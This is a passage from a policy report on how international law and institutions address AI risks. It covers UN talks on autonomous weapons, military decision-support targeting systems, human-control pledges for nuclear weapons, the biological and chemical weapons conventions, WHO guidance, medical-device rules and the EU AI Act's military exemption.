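After talks that ran past 4 a.m. on 21 November, the conference agreed on something weaker, giving the experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend what legal form it should take. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that this could include a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", although Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement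 concluded by the end of 2026.

The word "elaborate" is a step forward from the previous mandate because the group now has to develop an instrument, not just list its possible parts. But the mandate doesn't commit anyone to a treaty, and any member can still block one in 2028. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries pressed for binding rules while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia's procedural objections also caused several formal meetings to be cancelled, and the conference never reviewed how well states comply with the convention's existing rules.

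States that want a treaty could pursue it outside the current talks. In the UN General Assembly, where a majority can act, 163 states supported a call for negotiations in a committee vote in October 2026. States could also negotiate outside the UN, as governments did for the treaties on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* explains that the consensus required in the current talks tends to produce whatever the least willing state will accept. Leaving could produce stricter rules sooner, but without the countries that develop many of the weapons. The rules might still influence countries that don't join by making some weapons harder to defend in public or to sell.

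### Wider military AI

In June 2025 Guterres published the first UN report on military uses of AI beyond autonomous weapons, such as analysing intelligence or proposing targets. It was based on 49 submissions, 31 of them from states. A request for submissions on autonomous weapons a year earlier had drawn replies from 73 states, which suggests that fewer governments had a settled view of the wider subject.

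States told Guterres that AI could improve precision and protect civilians. They also warned that it could shorten the time for targeting decisions, weaken human control and cause unintended escalation. He recommended that states take concrete steps towards a dedicated and inclusive process on military AI. In December 2025 the General Assembly took a small step towards this by scheduling three days of informal exchanges in Geneva for June 2026. The vote was 167 to 5, with the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi against.

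Companies, researchers and campaigners could take part in the exchanges alongside governments. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, states were also to consider next steps, and the UN's disarmament office was to summarise the discussion. Nobody had a mandate to negotiate rules, so participants could identify common ground but not create obligations.

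The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible military AI in 2023. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed principles that included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, testing and training. China did not sign, nor did the United States, which has used AI to find targets more openly than any other country. About 60 countries, including the United States, had backed a similar but less detailed document in 2024.

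The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, wants stricter limits on weapons. Its working paper (ICRC, 2026) calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects users cannot predict. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. A house can become a lawful target when fighters use it, but recognising this requires a judgement about context that the ICRC does not want to leave to a sensor. The ICRC also holds that AI software advising commanders should support human judgement and leave legal responsibility with people.

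#### Why decision-support systems fall between the debates

A system that proposes a target for an officer to approve, such as Gospel, Lavender or Maven, falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon, even if the approval is a formality. The talks in Geneva therefore largely do not cover it. Such systems are discussed in the wider debate on military AI, which has produced only voluntary principles and exchanges of views.

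The deleted clause on human review might have narrowed the gap. It dealt with targets that AI identifies, and an army that accepted it for autonomous weapons would have found it awkward to hold its other software to a lower standard. But the report covered only autonomous weapons, so it would not have applied directly to Maven even with the clause.

Legal reviews of new weapons leave a similar gap. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires its members to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be lawful. States differ on whether this requirement covers targeting software, which can shape an attack without being a weapon. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, though the United States reviews weapons under its own policy.

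A treaty on decision-support systems would be hard to write. The same program may plan fuel deliveries and rank targets, and an inspector could not tell from the outside which suggestions an officer had followed. Rules about conduct would be more practical than rules about the software. Conduct rules could require armies to record when AI contributed to a strike, check protected sites against current data and keep the records for investigators. These duties would still apply if an army switched to a different system.

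### Nuclear weapons

Four of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear use. Britain, France and the United States did so together in 2022, in a paper for the conference that reviews the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, their countries' first joint statement on the matter.

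Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea do not appear to have made an equivalent national pledge. Russia's lack of a pledge matters most because Russia and the United States have the largest arsenals. Russia is also believed to maintain Perimeter, a Soviet-era system built to pass on a launch order if an attack killed the leadership. In most accounts, officers make the final decision, so a pledge might not require Russia to change anything.

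In their joint statement, Britain, France and the United States promised human involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use, while the US–Chinese statement covers only the decision itself. A president who launched missiles because software had wrongly reported an attack would still comply with the US–Chinese statement, since a human gave the order. The three-country statement does more to address false warnings, but it doesn't specify how much a person must do to check them.

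None of these pledges is legally binding, and other countries cannot verify them. An inspector can count missile silos but cannot easily establish what software a rival's early-warning centre uses or how much its officers trust it. The pledges still have some value. A government that does not want to delegate the decision gives up little by making one, and its officers can cite it as a public standard if someone later proposes delegation.

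Guterres has urged all nuclear-armed states to agree that only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons. In late 2025, the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and communications, but the United States and Russia voted against it. The US vote is compatible with its own pledge. Nuclear powers generally resist letting other states set conditions for their command systems, even conditions they say they already meet.

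### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has nearly 190 members. It forbids them to develop or hold biological agents of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. The ban applies regardless of where the agents come from or how they are produced, so it covers weapons designed with AI. Members must also prohibit such work on their territory, and a 2004 UN Security Council resolution requires all states to have laws against private groups acquiring these weapons.

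The Biological Weapons Convention has no system for checking that members comply. Talks to create one collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft protocol, arguing that inspections would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching violators. Members are supposed to share information about their laboratories each year, but many send nothing. The treaty's permanent office has only a few staff.

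Compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention is hard to verify because a laboratory can use the same equipment to make a vaccine or a weapon, and a dangerous quantity can be small. AI makes this harder by moving some of the work onto computers, where inspectors have nothing to sample. It could also help inspectors search trade records, scientific papers and satellite images for signs of a hidden programme. In September 2025 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Such a system could suggest where to look, but inspectors would still need access to a site to see what people are doing there, and the convention gives nobody a right to that access.

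Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have adopted no rules specific to AI. A working group they set up in 2022 has discussed a permanent body to advise them on new science, which could assess AI tools regularly. Members came close to a deal in December 2024 but failed to reach consensus. Until that body exists, each country has to judge the technology for itself or rely on assessments from outside the treaty.

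The ban on chemical weapons has a much stronger institution behind it, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which has 193 member states, about 500 staff and the right to inspect industrial plants. The OPCW has funded research on using AI to help carry out the ban and held a global conference on the subject in Morocco in October 2024. In 2025 a temporary working group of its scientific advisers began to study the dangers of AI and its uses for inspectors. The group can only recommend measures.

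The OPCW's routine inspections rely largely on lists of known dangerous chemicals and the substances used to make them. The drug-discovery experiment by Urbina and colleagues exposed a weakness in this approach, because the software generated toxic molecules that were not on the lists. The Chemical Weapons Convention would still forbid making them as weapons, since it bans any toxic chemical intended for a prohibited purpose, but a factory would not necessarily have to declare them. Members first added chemicals to the lists in 2019, 22 years after the treaty took effect, so updates cannot keep pace with such software. Inspectors would do better to look for suspicious combinations of equipment, orders and expertise.

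Both treaties mainly bind governments. Neither requires an AI developer to test a model, filter its answers or keep its parameters private. A member state could impose such duties through its own laws, but the treaties do not require it to.

### Health guidance and medical-device rules

The World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance in January 2024 on large multi-modal models, which can handle text, images and other kinds of data. It contains more than 40 recommendations for governments, developers and healthcare providers. For example, it recommends that governments assign a regulator to assess and approve models for use in health care, and require independent audits after release. The recommendations are not binding, although a country can write them into law.

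The guidance deals mainly with error, bias and privacy. It warns that models can produce false or incomplete statements, that poor training data can disadvantage some patients, and that doctors may overlook mistakes they would otherwise have caught. It also covers one deliberate threat, cyberattacks that expose patient data or make a model untrustworthy. But a hospital could follow all its advice on bias and still have no plan for an employee who tampers with the model.

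WHO deals with weapons-related misuse of biology separately, in its 2022 framework for the responsible use of the life sciences. In it, WHO asks governments, funders and laboratories to assess whether research could cause harm. The framework is also voluntary. The split reflects WHO's two audiences, clinicians and biologists, whose work carries different risks. However, both groups can use the same general-purpose model, and neither document sets a single standard for how much biology a developer should let the model explain.

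Medical-device laws are binding, but whether they apply to a product depends on the purpose its manufacturer declares. Software sold to detect cancer is a medical device in the EU and the United States, and its maker must show that it is safe and performs as claimed. These laws usually don't cover a general chatbot whose developer doesn't offer it for diagnosis, even if millions of people describe their symptoms to it.

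US law also excludes some software that advises doctors, provided they can review the basis for its advice and need not rely on it. As with the military gap, the software avoids the stricter category because a human could check its output. In the trial in Pakistan, doctors with AI training did worse when they received flawed advice, which shows why the ability to check advice is a weak substitute for evidence that doctors actually check it.

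Medical device rules were written mainly to prevent error, but they now cover some attacks. Since 2023, US law has required manufacturers of many internet-connected medical devices to plan how they will find and fix security weaknesses. EU rules call for protection against unauthorised access. These duties could make it harder to tamper with a clinical system. They would do little about a chatbot set up to spread false cures or software that an insurer uses to refuse care, because neither is normally sold as a medical device.

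### The military exemption in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest binding law on AI that bears on these dangers. It treats much medical AI as high-risk and will require manufacturers to manage risks, document their systems and provide for human oversight once those rules apply. It also deals with deliberate misuse more directly than health rules do, by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A code of practice that helps them comply lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers among these risks.

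The act does not apply to AI systems that people supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The exemption depends on the system's purpose, so it covers private contractors as well as defence ministries. A program built only to select targets for an army is exempt. If the police later used the same program to search for suspects, the act would apply to that use.

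A company that sells a general-purpose model to hospitals and armies must meet the act's civilian rules for the version it offers to the public, but an army's own use of the model remains exempt. The army may benefit from tests the company ran for its other customers. However, those tests would not measure how often the model mistakes an ambulance for a military vehicle, and the act does not require anyone to test for this.

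EU lawmakers justified the exemption on the grounds that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. They also stated in the act's preamble that international law is the more appropriate framework for AI used with lethal force. The second reason is a good one, because a law designed for products such as medical scanners and hiring software would give poor guidance on whether an attack is lawful. But international law has no equivalent of the act's detailed duties to test, document and monitor a system. The exemption therefore leaves each country to decide whether its armed forces must meet standards as strict as those for a hospital, and whether anyone outside the armed forces may check.
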